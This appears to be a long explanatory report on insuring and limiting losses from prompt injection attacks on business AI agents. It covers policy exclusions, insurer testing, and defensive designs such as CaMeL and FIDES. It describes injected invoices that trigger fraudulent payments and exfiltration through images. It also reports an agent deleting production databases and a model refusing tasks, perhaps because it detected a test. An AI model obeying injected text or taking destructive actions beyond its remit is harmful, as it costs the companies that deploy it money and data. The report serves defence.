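Insurers can use cyber claims to estimate the size of a loss, but it is harder to use them to estimate how often losses will occur. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, examined 357 public AI incidents. In 329 of them (92%), no standard cyber control, such as patching software, would have helped. The incidents include discrimination and other harms that need no attacker, so the 92% doesn't apply specifically to hijacked agents. But it suggests that insurers can't assume AI losses will follow the pattern of cyber losses.

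Surveys are another possible source of data. In a September 2026 survey of 501 US technology and security managers, 57% reported a confirmed case in the past year of an AI agent acting on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content, according to *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026). IRONSCALES, which sells email security, paid for the survey and defined such cases broadly. The survey has no data on losses, so an insurer can't use it to estimate the cost of a typical case.

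Insurers can also write scenarios and ask experts how likely they are. Scenarios help estimate the size of a loss and the number of customers it might reach, but the likelihood still rests on the experts' judgement. Trout and colleagues doubt that this judgement is good at present. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and on what terms) thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence of poor judgement.

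Old data can also make cover too expensive. AIUC estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. An insurer still using the 2023 rate would have overestimated incident frequency in 2025 about fivefold. AIUC calls the data noisy, and its index mixes many kinds of failure.

### Can an attack success rate set a premium?

The remaining option is to test the customer's own agent. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results in place of missing claims data. Their formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system, the sector and accumulation (the risk that one cause produces many claims). Ordinary performance tests would estimate how often the agent fails, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack it, would estimate how severe a failure could be.

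They don't recommend pricing from a public benchmark. They argue that benchmarks are useful for a first sorting of applicants but less useful for pricing one company's agent, because two companies can run the same model with very different safeguards.

Premiums would also depend on the choice of attacker. If an insurer had set them in proportion to Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 on coding, switching to the stronger version of Shade would have raised them sixfold.

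An insurer would have to show that a success rate predicts claims before using it as a rating factor, which is anything that moves a premium up or down. It could test every customer's agent at the start of a year and compare losses at the end. Suppose 1% of companies with poor results have a loss, and 0.5% of those with good results do. The insurer would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would also have to rule out other explanations, since a company with a well-defended agent may also check its payments more carefully. And the relationship would have to hold for next year's models and attackers.

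*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works on an earlier step, translating an agent's observed behaviour and its customer's exposure into the loss figures an insurance contract needs. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn which tests best predict losses only by auditing many customers over time. Until then, an underwriter can use a success rate to help decide which questions to ask, but has little basis for a formula that turns it into a price.

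Red teaming is also a doubtful way to limit severity. Trout and colleagues argue that an agent has a smaller tail risk if it makes no unauthorised payments under sustained attack. But Claude Code's auto mode withstood 720 attempts and then failed against a new attack within weeks. A daily cap in the payment system is a much firmer basis for a lower premium, because it limits the loss whichever attack succeeds. Trout and colleagues do want bigger discounts for defences that work by design than for filters. Cyber insurers already take up to 25% off premiums for excellent security.

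### What liability insurers have excluded

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered some AI losses by default. Insurers are now closing that gap. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard US policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions:

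| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses". Any agent built on a language model fits that definition.

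These forms matter less to the finance director than the headlines suggest, because general liability insurance pays when a company harms other people and wouldn't normally replace money stolen from its own account. They could matter more after a data leak. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) includes general liability among the policies that may cover privacy claims over biometric technology.

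By mid-2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 US states. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed such exclusions. Kenneally warns that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it, so a buyer has to read the endorsements, or amendments, attached to its own policy to see whether it contains one.

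Exclusions in professional policies could hurt some buyers more. If an accounting firm's hijacked agent sends a client's money to a thief, the firm would normally claim on its professional liability insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that 39 of the threats fell under a single exclusion, which the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote for professional, directors' and fiduciary policies.

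In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how broadly the new exclusions apply. One reason, according to Phillips, is that a broad exclusion lets an insurer contest a claim because someone used an AI tool, even if human error was the main cause. If a clerk approves a false invoice after reading an AI summary of it, the insurer and the policyholder would each have an argument.

### Is a hijacked agent a security breach?

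A prompt injection loss fits more naturally under cyber insurance, and most cyber insurers haven't excluded AI. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), they are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. QBE, for example, says its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

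Most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access. In a prompt injection, the attacker never logs in. The agent moves the money or data with permissions the company gave it. Leung and colleagues say it is an open question whether injecting a model counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". A company whose agent leaks a database probably has a reasonable claim, since an outsider caused the theft. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code ended with his program running on the user's computer, which looks even more like an ordinary break-in.

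Coverage for a fraudulent payment is less clear. Companies often insure against fraud through a crime policy, but wording written for a fraudster who deceives an employee may not cover a fraudster who deceives software. Leung and colleagues report a similar dispute over whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under such policies. The finance director should ask her insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers a payment made by a hijacked agent.

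Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes helpful endorsements that some cyber insurers have added. Under these, a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and instructions from a deepfake, such as a cloned voice, can trigger fraud cover. He also warns about losses with no attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used valid credentials to delete its production databases in nine seconds, so a policy that requires an intruder might pay nothing. Prompt injection involves an intruder of a sort, but the company needs logs that show it. If it can't find the email that hijacked its agent, the loss will look like PocketOS's.

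Even insurers hesitate to say publicly which policies these losses fall under. In September 2026, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses, including a deepfake payment fraud and a data breach. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they wrote that each loss would involve different policies but did not name them.

### Policies written for AI

A small market exists for affirmative cover, which is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. The last column below gives Leung and colleagues' count of how many of 55 threats each provider appears to cover, based on its public material.

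| Provider | Type of cover | Threats covered |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for agent failures, with a limit of $50 million and an audit against the AIUC-1 standard | 44 |
| Coalition | AI endorsement within a cyber policy | 41 |
| Armilla | AI liability, with a limit of $25 million since January 2026 | 30 |
| Testudo | AI liability backed by Lloyd's insurers, on sale since January 2026 | 22 |
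| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems and agents | 16 |
| Munich Re aiSure | Backing for a supplier's guarantee of how well its model performs, since 2018 | 12 |

Leung and colleagues based these counts on public material, including product pages and press releases, because the signed contracts are mostly private. They count a threat as covered if the public description names it or uses broad enough language, and they expect a stricter standard of evidence to give much lower counts. AIUC's 44 therefore measures the breadth of the cover it advertises. A buyer who wants to compare AIUC with Armilla needs to read both contracts.

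The triggers for payment also differ. Munich Re's product pays when a model falls short of a promised level of performance. A buyer could lose a large sum to one hijacking while the model still met a target of 99% accuracy. AIUC's and Armilla's liability policies are closer to the risk of prompt injection. But liability insurance pays claims that other people bring, so the finance director would have to check whether it also covers her company's own losses.

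A newer company, Harbor, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure against losses from those it fails to block. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million in October. A single large cyber loss could exceed that, so a buyer should ask which larger insurer, if any, backs Harbor's policies.

None of the insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied expressly covers or excludes the lethal trifecta. They think a company should remove one of the trifecta's three elements before looking for insurance, and that underwriters should ask about all three before offering coverage.

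Affirmative policies may also exclude failures that affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including "systemic defects", because one such failure could produce thousands of claims. An insurer might argue that this exclusion covers an injection that works on every customer of a model. Trout and colleagues concede that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's set-up caused a loss. Before signing, a buyer should find out how the insurer would classify an attack like EchoLeak, which exploited a weakness that Microsoft's customers shared.

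### What stays with the buyer

An insurer pays only up to the policy limit, and often less for AI claims. In Salangsang's example, a $5 million cyber insurance programme pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. If the finance director had the same terms in pounds and her agent lost £2 million, the company would bear at least £1.5 million. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach.

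With Fable 5.1, the company's chance of losing more than £500,000 in a year was about five times the finance director's limit. Insurance could bring that chance below her limit only if the insurer paid in more than four out of five such cases, and paid enough each time to bring the company's share under £500,000. If the policy caps AI claims at £500,000, the payout can do this only for losses up to £1 million. It is hard to know whether an insurer would pay that reliably, because nobody has tested the policy wording in court.

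A payment also can't make leaked records private again. Many cyber policies include a 24-hour hotline and access to lawyers and investigators, who can limit the damage after a leak. This helps a hospital whose agent has exposed patient records, but it isn't enough if the hospital has decided that such a leak must never happen.

The vendor will usually carry little of the remaining risk. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that developers offer software "as is" and disclaim liability in their contracts. When a vendor accepts some liability in a business contract, the amount is commonly capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the finance director's company pays £60,000 a year for its agent, the vendor would owe at most £60,000 of a £2 million loss under such a cap, and only if the contract made it liable for that loss.

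Some vendors also offer indemnities, which are promises to pay for certain claims against the customer. The best-known ones, which Microsoft and Google introduced in 2023, cover claims that an AI product infringed someone's intellectual property, but they don't cover a payment to a thief.

A vendor with a million customers would want to cap its liability even if it trusted its own success rates, because a single attack could lead many of those customers to file claims. A low cap therefore isn't proof that the vendor doubts its figures. Large buyers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, and they can ask for an insurer-backed guarantee. Armilla sells a warranty that AI vendors can offer to their customers. A vendor that claims a near-zero attack success rate should at least be willing to discuss such a warranty.

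### Will insurers make agents safer?

Supporters of AI insurance think it will reduce losses as well as transfer them. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all work or have worked for AIUC, compare it with the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin helped bring to Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. They argue that an insurer loses money when a customer's agent fails, so it has a reason to test honestly, charge careless customers more and teach the rest what works.

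Anaesthesia offers one of the best precedents. US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims, studied what had gone wrong and drew up safer practices. Trout and colleagues report premium cuts of 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and drugs probably explain some of the decline.

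Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are sceptical of insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. The missing data is one reason for doubt, but the comparison with anaesthesia has other weaknesses. Attackers look for ways around defences against prompt injection, whereas nobody was trying to defeat the practices that protected patients in 1985, so those practices still worked in 1990. Three providers also account for over 80% of companies' use of AI models, so one flaw could harm many companies on the same day, which doesn't happen to the patients of different doctors. Finally, a company can't repair the model it rents in the way that an anaesthetist can adopt a safer practice.

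The last objection is only partly right, because a company can still restrict what the agent can do, and an insurer can make that a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to need minimum standards of this kind. They also propose repeating technical tests about every quarter, since an annual certificate may describe a model the customer no longer runs.

The incentives are weaker than they appear. Leung and colleagues describe AIUC, Armilla and Testudo as managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers put up most of the money. Such a firm may lose its backers if its policies lose money, but it also earns more by selling more policies. AIUC also created the standard that its customers must meet. One of its employees, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether outside checks on AI will become a box-ticking exercise. A certificate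 is more useful to a buyer if it comes with the test results and the name of the insurer that would pay a claim.

### The ransomware precedent

Ransomware is a better test of insurers' influence than anaesthesia because, like prompt injection, it involves attackers who adapt. Criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them, and cyber insurance often covers the ransom.

According to Trout and colleagues, competition for customers made insurers slow to require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, and premiums jumped. Insurers then had the bargaining power to demand better security, and multi-factor authentication became a common condition of cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making it standard.

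There is some evidence that the demands worked. In a survey of German businesses that Trout and colleagues cite, insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insured companies may have been better run to begin with, so insurance may not explain the whole difference.

Trout and colleagues also compare insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The gap between the best and worst 25% of US cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which they attribute partly to careful selection and advice. This is weaker evidence, because sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between best and worst, and a year with more large claims would widen it even if insurers differed only in luck.

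Insurance may also have encouraged the attacks, since an insured victim can more easily afford a ransom. That effect should be smaller for a hijacked payment, where the thief gets the money without the victim agreeing to pay. The effect could return if a thief used an agent to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private.

The precedent therefore supports both sides. Insurers did raise security standards, but only after heavy losses, and they could demand a simple control. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a limit on permissions, which is harder for an outsider to check than a login screen and makes an agent less useful.

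The market in 2026 looks more like the years before the surge than the years after it. Virima's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance* cites figures from the rating agency AM Best showing that US cyber insurers' loss ratio rose for a second year, to 53% in 2025, while prices fell for eight quarters in a row. Insurers competing on price can't easily turn customers away or ask them to restrict their agents. If the finance director gets a cheap quote and few questions about what her agent can pay, the reason is probably this competition more than any judgement that the agent is safe.

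## Which designs limit the damage when an injection succeeds?

Training, filters and warnings make it less likely that an attacker fools the model, while limits on permissions remove actions that a fooled model could take. Only such limits can meet the finance director's demand that no payment ever reach an unapproved account, because even a filter that misses just one false invoice in a million can let a payment through.

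In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so a design that follows the rule has to give up some usefulness.

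### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something outside the conversation, or communicate with outsiders.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers fraudulent payments, because property C includes any change the agent makes.

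The finance director's invoice agent has all three properties. She could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted suppliers, though a criminal who takes over a supplier's mailbox could still send it an injection. Or she could restrict C by allowing payments only to approved accounts.

The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of an injection. Meta warns that it doesn't stop an injection from putting misinformation in the agent's answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The drawback depends on which property the buyer gives up. An agent can also change which property it gives up during a session, for example by researching on the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

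### An assistant that summarises email

Suppose an assistant summarises a manager's inbox, which contains private mail and messages from strangers, and one of the strangers hijacks the assistant. The possible damage depends on whether the assistant can send email and whether a single copy of the model reads all the mail.

| Possible loss | Can send | Cannot send | Cannot send, separate copy for each message |
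|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker receives private mail | Yes | No | No |
| Colleagues get a fraudulent request from the manager's address | Yes | No | No |
| The summary hides or distorts other people's messages | Yes | Yes | No |
| The summary of the attacker's own message is false | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "No" answers for private mail hold only if the company blocks every other way for data to leave. EchoLeak sent data out by loading an image, so the program that displays the summary must not load images or show links that the model wrote. The assistant also shouldn't be able to delete or move mail.

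A false summary can still do serious damage. The manager might read that a supplier has new bank details and that the finance department has confirmed them, and then make the payment personally. No restriction on the assistant would prevent that.

This danger is smaller when a separate copy of the model, with no tools and no access to other mail, summarizes each message. A malicious message can then falsify only its own summary, and its sender could have lied in the message anyway. Ordinary software should print the sender's real address beside each summary. A summary can still remove clues, such as clumsy writing, that would have made the manager suspicious. The assistant also becomes less useful, because it can't notice that one message cancels another.

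As a compromise, a company could let the assistant send mail only to colleagues. The attacker would no longer receive private mail directly, but Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that a hijacked assistant could still ask a colleague to approve a sensitive action.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. The last column of the table partly draws out what their descriptions imply.

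| Pattern | How it works | What an injection in outside text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read the text | Developers must foresee every action |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email | The agent can't react to what it reads |
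| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | The task must split up by document |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads it but has no tools | Falsify the text that the reading model returns | Planning is harder when the text is hidden |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Alter the data that the program handles | The program must anticipate every case |
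| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the answer, since the pattern guards against malicious requests | The model loses context |

The paper illustrates map-reduce with an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, those instructions can only cause the malicious file to be counted as an invoice.

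An agent that pays invoices needs more than a fixed plan. "Read the invoice, then pay it" is the same plan whether the invoice is real or fake, and the invoice supplies the account number. The finance director also needs a rule about where that number may come from.

### CaMeL fixes the plan and tracks the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns:

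1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program.
2. When the program has to interpret outside text, it calls a second model that has no tools. The planning model never sees the answer.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks a policy, such as "the account number must come from the approved list".

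The program is written before any outside text arrives, so that text can't add an action to it. The text can still affect which planned actions happen. If the program pays any invoice that is due, a false due date can trigger a payment. The policy check protects the account number only if somebody has written the right policy.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces the useful work agents complete. They split each task among several agents, all running CaMeL. Some tasks involved industrial maintenance, and others were office, banking and travel tasks adapted from AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

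| Model | Industrial tasks, without / with CaMeL | Office, banking and travel tasks, without / with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% / 82.1% | 86.6% / 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% / 67.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% / 64.3% | 78.4% / 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% / 55.4% | 76.3% / 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% / 20.5% | 27.8% / 13.4% |

The average loss on the industrial tasks was 21.6 percentage points. Stronger models tended to lose less, and GPT-5.5's loss was within the margin of error, but Fable 5 lost over 21 points. (Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks in the other set, perhaps because it detected a security test. On the tasks it accepted, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.) Most failures happened because a task turned out partway through to need another step, which the agent couldn't add. The tests ran without data policies, so the losses don't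 include useful work that the policy check would block.

Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent put outside text into its instructions to another agent, which then trusted that text. Sending such text through a separate channel stopped every attack but lowered scores on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points. A company that links several agents should therefore ask whether the protection carries over from one agent to the next.

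The software can have flaws too. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's data tracking can miss some cases where untrusted data has influenced a value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's programs are written in Python, whose flexible features prevent strong guarantees about where data flows.

### FIDES labels the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent change its plan as it works. Each piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the model produces from several pieces of data gets the strictest of their labels. Before a tool runs, ordinary software compares the labels with that tool's policy and can block a payment if a stranger's email has influenced the decision to pay.

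FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model. To keep the agent useful, it lets the main model ask an isolated model about that text, and the answers can be limited to a fixed set. The invoice agent could ask which of 30 approved suppliers sent an invoice. An attacker might cause the isolated model to choose the wrong supplier but couldn't introduce a new account.

In a test on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text without enforcing policies reduced that to 21, about as many as succeeded against the best filter-like defence in the comparison. When policies were also enforced, no attacks succeeded. Hiding the text made hijacking less likely, but the policy check was needed to rule out the harmful action.

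The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tools are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are correct. It covers only direct flows of data, so an outsider might still learn something from which actions the agent takes.

The cost was high with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies | Share of tasks where the right action depends on outside content |
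|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Across all 97 tasks, completion fell from about 82% to 52%. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Costa and colleagues consider many of the banking failures correct, because in those tasks the user tells the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

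A better model can't remove this limit, because when an action has to depend on outside content, honest and malicious instructions come through the same channel. AutoDojo's attacker did best on tasks like these. For such tasks, the buyer has to vouch for the source, have a person decide, or leave the task to staff.

### Fewer finished tasks or fewer approvals?

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to designs like FIDES because they compare a restricted agent that gets no human help with an unrestricted agent that no careful company would leave unsupervised. It would be fairer to compare how much each agent can do without asking for approval.

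With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES that takes the policies into account when planning, finished 59.1%. Most of the researchers behind the comparison work at Microsoft, which developed FIDES, but this is the right comparison for a company that would otherwise have staff approve every payment.

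Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. A ten-item to-do list then needs one approval instead of ten. But if the document contains a hidden instruction, vouching for the document makes that instruction trusted too.

Labels can also become too strict as work goes on, since anything that touches restricted data becomes restricted itself. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using thousands of artificial tasks and no language model. Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents reduced the problem. Dividing the work among more agents also reduced it, but added connections to monitor. No arrangement eliminated it, so companies also need a safe way to relax labels.

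*APPA* (2026), whose corresponding author works for the company Archestra, offers the agent permitted ways to continue instead of just stopping it. The agent completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. By the rule of three, that result alone supports a 95% upper bound of about 0.23% on the attack success rate, and only for attacks like those tested.

The computing cost of these designs varies with the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 computer-use tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that CaMeL used more than twice as many tokens on AgentDojo as two other designs that restrict the agent's actions.

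### What happens when the policy is wrong?

These designs have begun to reach products. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent.

If a developer forgets to label a tool, the Agent Framework version treats the tool as trusted and its data as public. If that tool reads suppliers' email, the software will treat an attacker's invoice like an instruction from the company. The guarantee still holds mathematically, but the software is trusting the wrong source. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. A buyer can insist on that default now and test it by sending the agent a harmless instruction from an outside address.

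Policies also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, safe but "high-maintenance" because staff must configure each new capability. Staff who find a policy too strict may loosen it until the agent works again, which weakens the protection.

### Do people read approval prompts?

The Rule of Two and FIDES both fall back on human approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than a single command.

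The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence. They caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an employee would, and Anthropic had a product to promote as a replacement for approval prompts. Still, a finance clerk who approves payments all day could lose attention in the same way.

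Many users also switch the approval prompts off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 commercial systems that ask for approval while the agent works. Many have an "always allow" button, and each click lets the agent do more without asking. Among Claude Code users, 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts.

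Better approval prompts help people reject unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 (24%) with one that explained the consequences. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. With a plain log of the agent's actions, they approved 39 unsafe requests, and the difference between the log and the explanatory prompt could be chance.

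Approval probably works best when it is rare, which is another reason to value a design that needs fewer approvals.

### Do layered safeguards multiply?

Suppose an injection fools the model 1% of the time and a filter misses 10% of injections. A vendor might multiply the two and advertise a failure rate of 0.1%. The correct calculation is:

P(both fail) = P(model fooled) × P(filter misses, given that the model is fooled)

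The second factor is 10% only if the two failures are independent. The combined rate could be anywhere from zero, if the filter catches every attack that fools the model, to 1%, if it misses them all and so adds nothing. Buyers can't tell from the two separate figures where in that range a product falls.

Anthropic's study with testers compared people and an automatic check on the same commands, so it can show whether the two fail independently. The automatic check missed 116 of 1,053 commands, and people caught 6 of those (5%). Of the 937 it blocked, people caught 137 (15%). So people did worse on the commands where a second safeguard was needed. If the failures had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The difference is unlikely to be chance, though several testers may have seen the same commands, which would make that less certain.

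Multiplying the failure rates would have been only slightly wrong there, but nobody was trying to beat both checks at once. An attacker who adapts can look for text that beats both. Kolluri and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 100% of the time against a combination of two training-based defences. In the coding tests, Anthropic's filters also stopped a much smaller share of otherwise successful attacks on Sonnet 5 than on Opus 5. None of this evidence supports assuming that layers fail independently, so a test of the combination should use an attacker who targets every layer at once.

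Layers that can fail are still worth having, especially for a company that watches for blocked attempts. Filters and training are also among the few defences against harms that restricting permissions can't prevent, such as a false summary.

Safeguards that fail for different reasons should be closer to independent. For example, a list of approved payment accounts fails if a clerk adds a fraudster's account by mistake, and text that fools a model doesn't make that mistake more likely. But an attacker could target both safeguards by sending the clerk a convincing change of bank details before sending the agent the invoice.

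## How should a buyer decide whether to deploy?

A buyer can reach a decision in five steps, and success rates come in only at the fourth:

1. Name the outcomes that must not happen.
2. Find which of the agent's permissions make each outcome possible.
3. Remove those permissions, or refuse the deployment.
4. Use success rates to compare the options that are left.
5. Decide which remaining losses to insure and which to bear.

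This order starts with what the buyer controls. A company can check and change what its agent can pay. The success rate depends on attackers, and in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 it ranged from 0.07% to 56.87%. A buyer who starts with the rate may also treat a low one as a reason to grant more permissions, which increases the possible loss.

Mascellino reports that in August 2026 the NCSC told organisations to start by working out how much autonomy a system needs and what could go wrong. "Excessive agency", where an agent can do more than its job requires, rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. According to Coker, OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, making each tool do less and narrowing its permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which analysts start from unacceptable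 losses and work back to the actions that could cause them.

The third step is strict only for outcomes that must be impossible. If the risk owner will accept a small probability of such an outcome, a low enough success rate could in principle justify deployment. The hypothetical example below tests whether it does.

### From outcomes to permissions

Each outcome on the list of unacceptable outcomes should be specific enough to trace to a permission, such as "more than $1 million goes to someone we don't owe" rather than "the agent is hijacked." The risk owner should write the list before seeing any vendor's figures, so that the figures can't influence the limits. She should also sign it because, according to DIGIT, the NCSC wants a named person to answer for the decision to deploy and for the access granted.

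For an agent that handles invoices, the list might begin like this:

| Outcome that must not happen | Permissions that make it possible | What the buyer could remove |
|---|---|---|
| A large payment to a thief | Releasing payments, changing suppliers' bank details | Both |
| A leak of all suppliers' records | Reading every record, contacting outside servers | Access to records beyond the current invoice |
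| Loss of the payment history | Deleting entries in the ledger and its backups | The power to delete |

Some permissions are easy to overlook. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which runs in isolation, could still connect to Anthropic's servers. VentureBeat reports that days after the launch, researchers at PromptArmor used that connection to steal confidential files.

The buyer also has to check what other software does with the agent's output. In the Australian agency's hypothetical procurement case, other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. Removing an agent's ability to make payments gives no protection if another program automatically pays every invoice the agent approves.

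### An invented accounts-payable agent

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to read and pay suppliers' invoices. The agent receives about 500 injection attempts a year, of which 0.1% succeed, or about 0.5 a year. Of the successful injections, 99% cost the company $20,000 each and 1% cost $20 million each, always through false payments. The company will tolerate a $20 million loss at most once in 1,000 years.

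The average cost of a successful injection is:

0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $20,000,000 = $219,800

At 0.5 a year, the average loss is about $110,000. The large loss happens 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. Over a five-year contract, that is a 2.5% chance, which exceeds the company's limit of 0.5%.

A rival model has half the prompt injection success rate. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls to about $55,000 and the large loss happens once in 400 years. The rival is clearly better but still fails.

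Now suppose the company takes away the agent's authority to pay and lets it only propose payments. Separate software makes the payments, only to accounts on an approved list, and stops when proposals not yet checked against orders total $200,000. No hijacking can then cost more than $200,000. The table treats every attack that would have cost $20 million as costing the full $200,000.

| Set-up | Average loss a year | $20 million loss | Within the limit? |
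|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, can pay | $109,900 | Once in 200 years | No |
| Better model, can pay | $54,950 | Once in 400 years | No |
| Current model, cannot pay | $10,900 | Ruled out by the cap | Yes |
| Better model, cannot pay | $5,450 | Ruled out by the cap | Yes |

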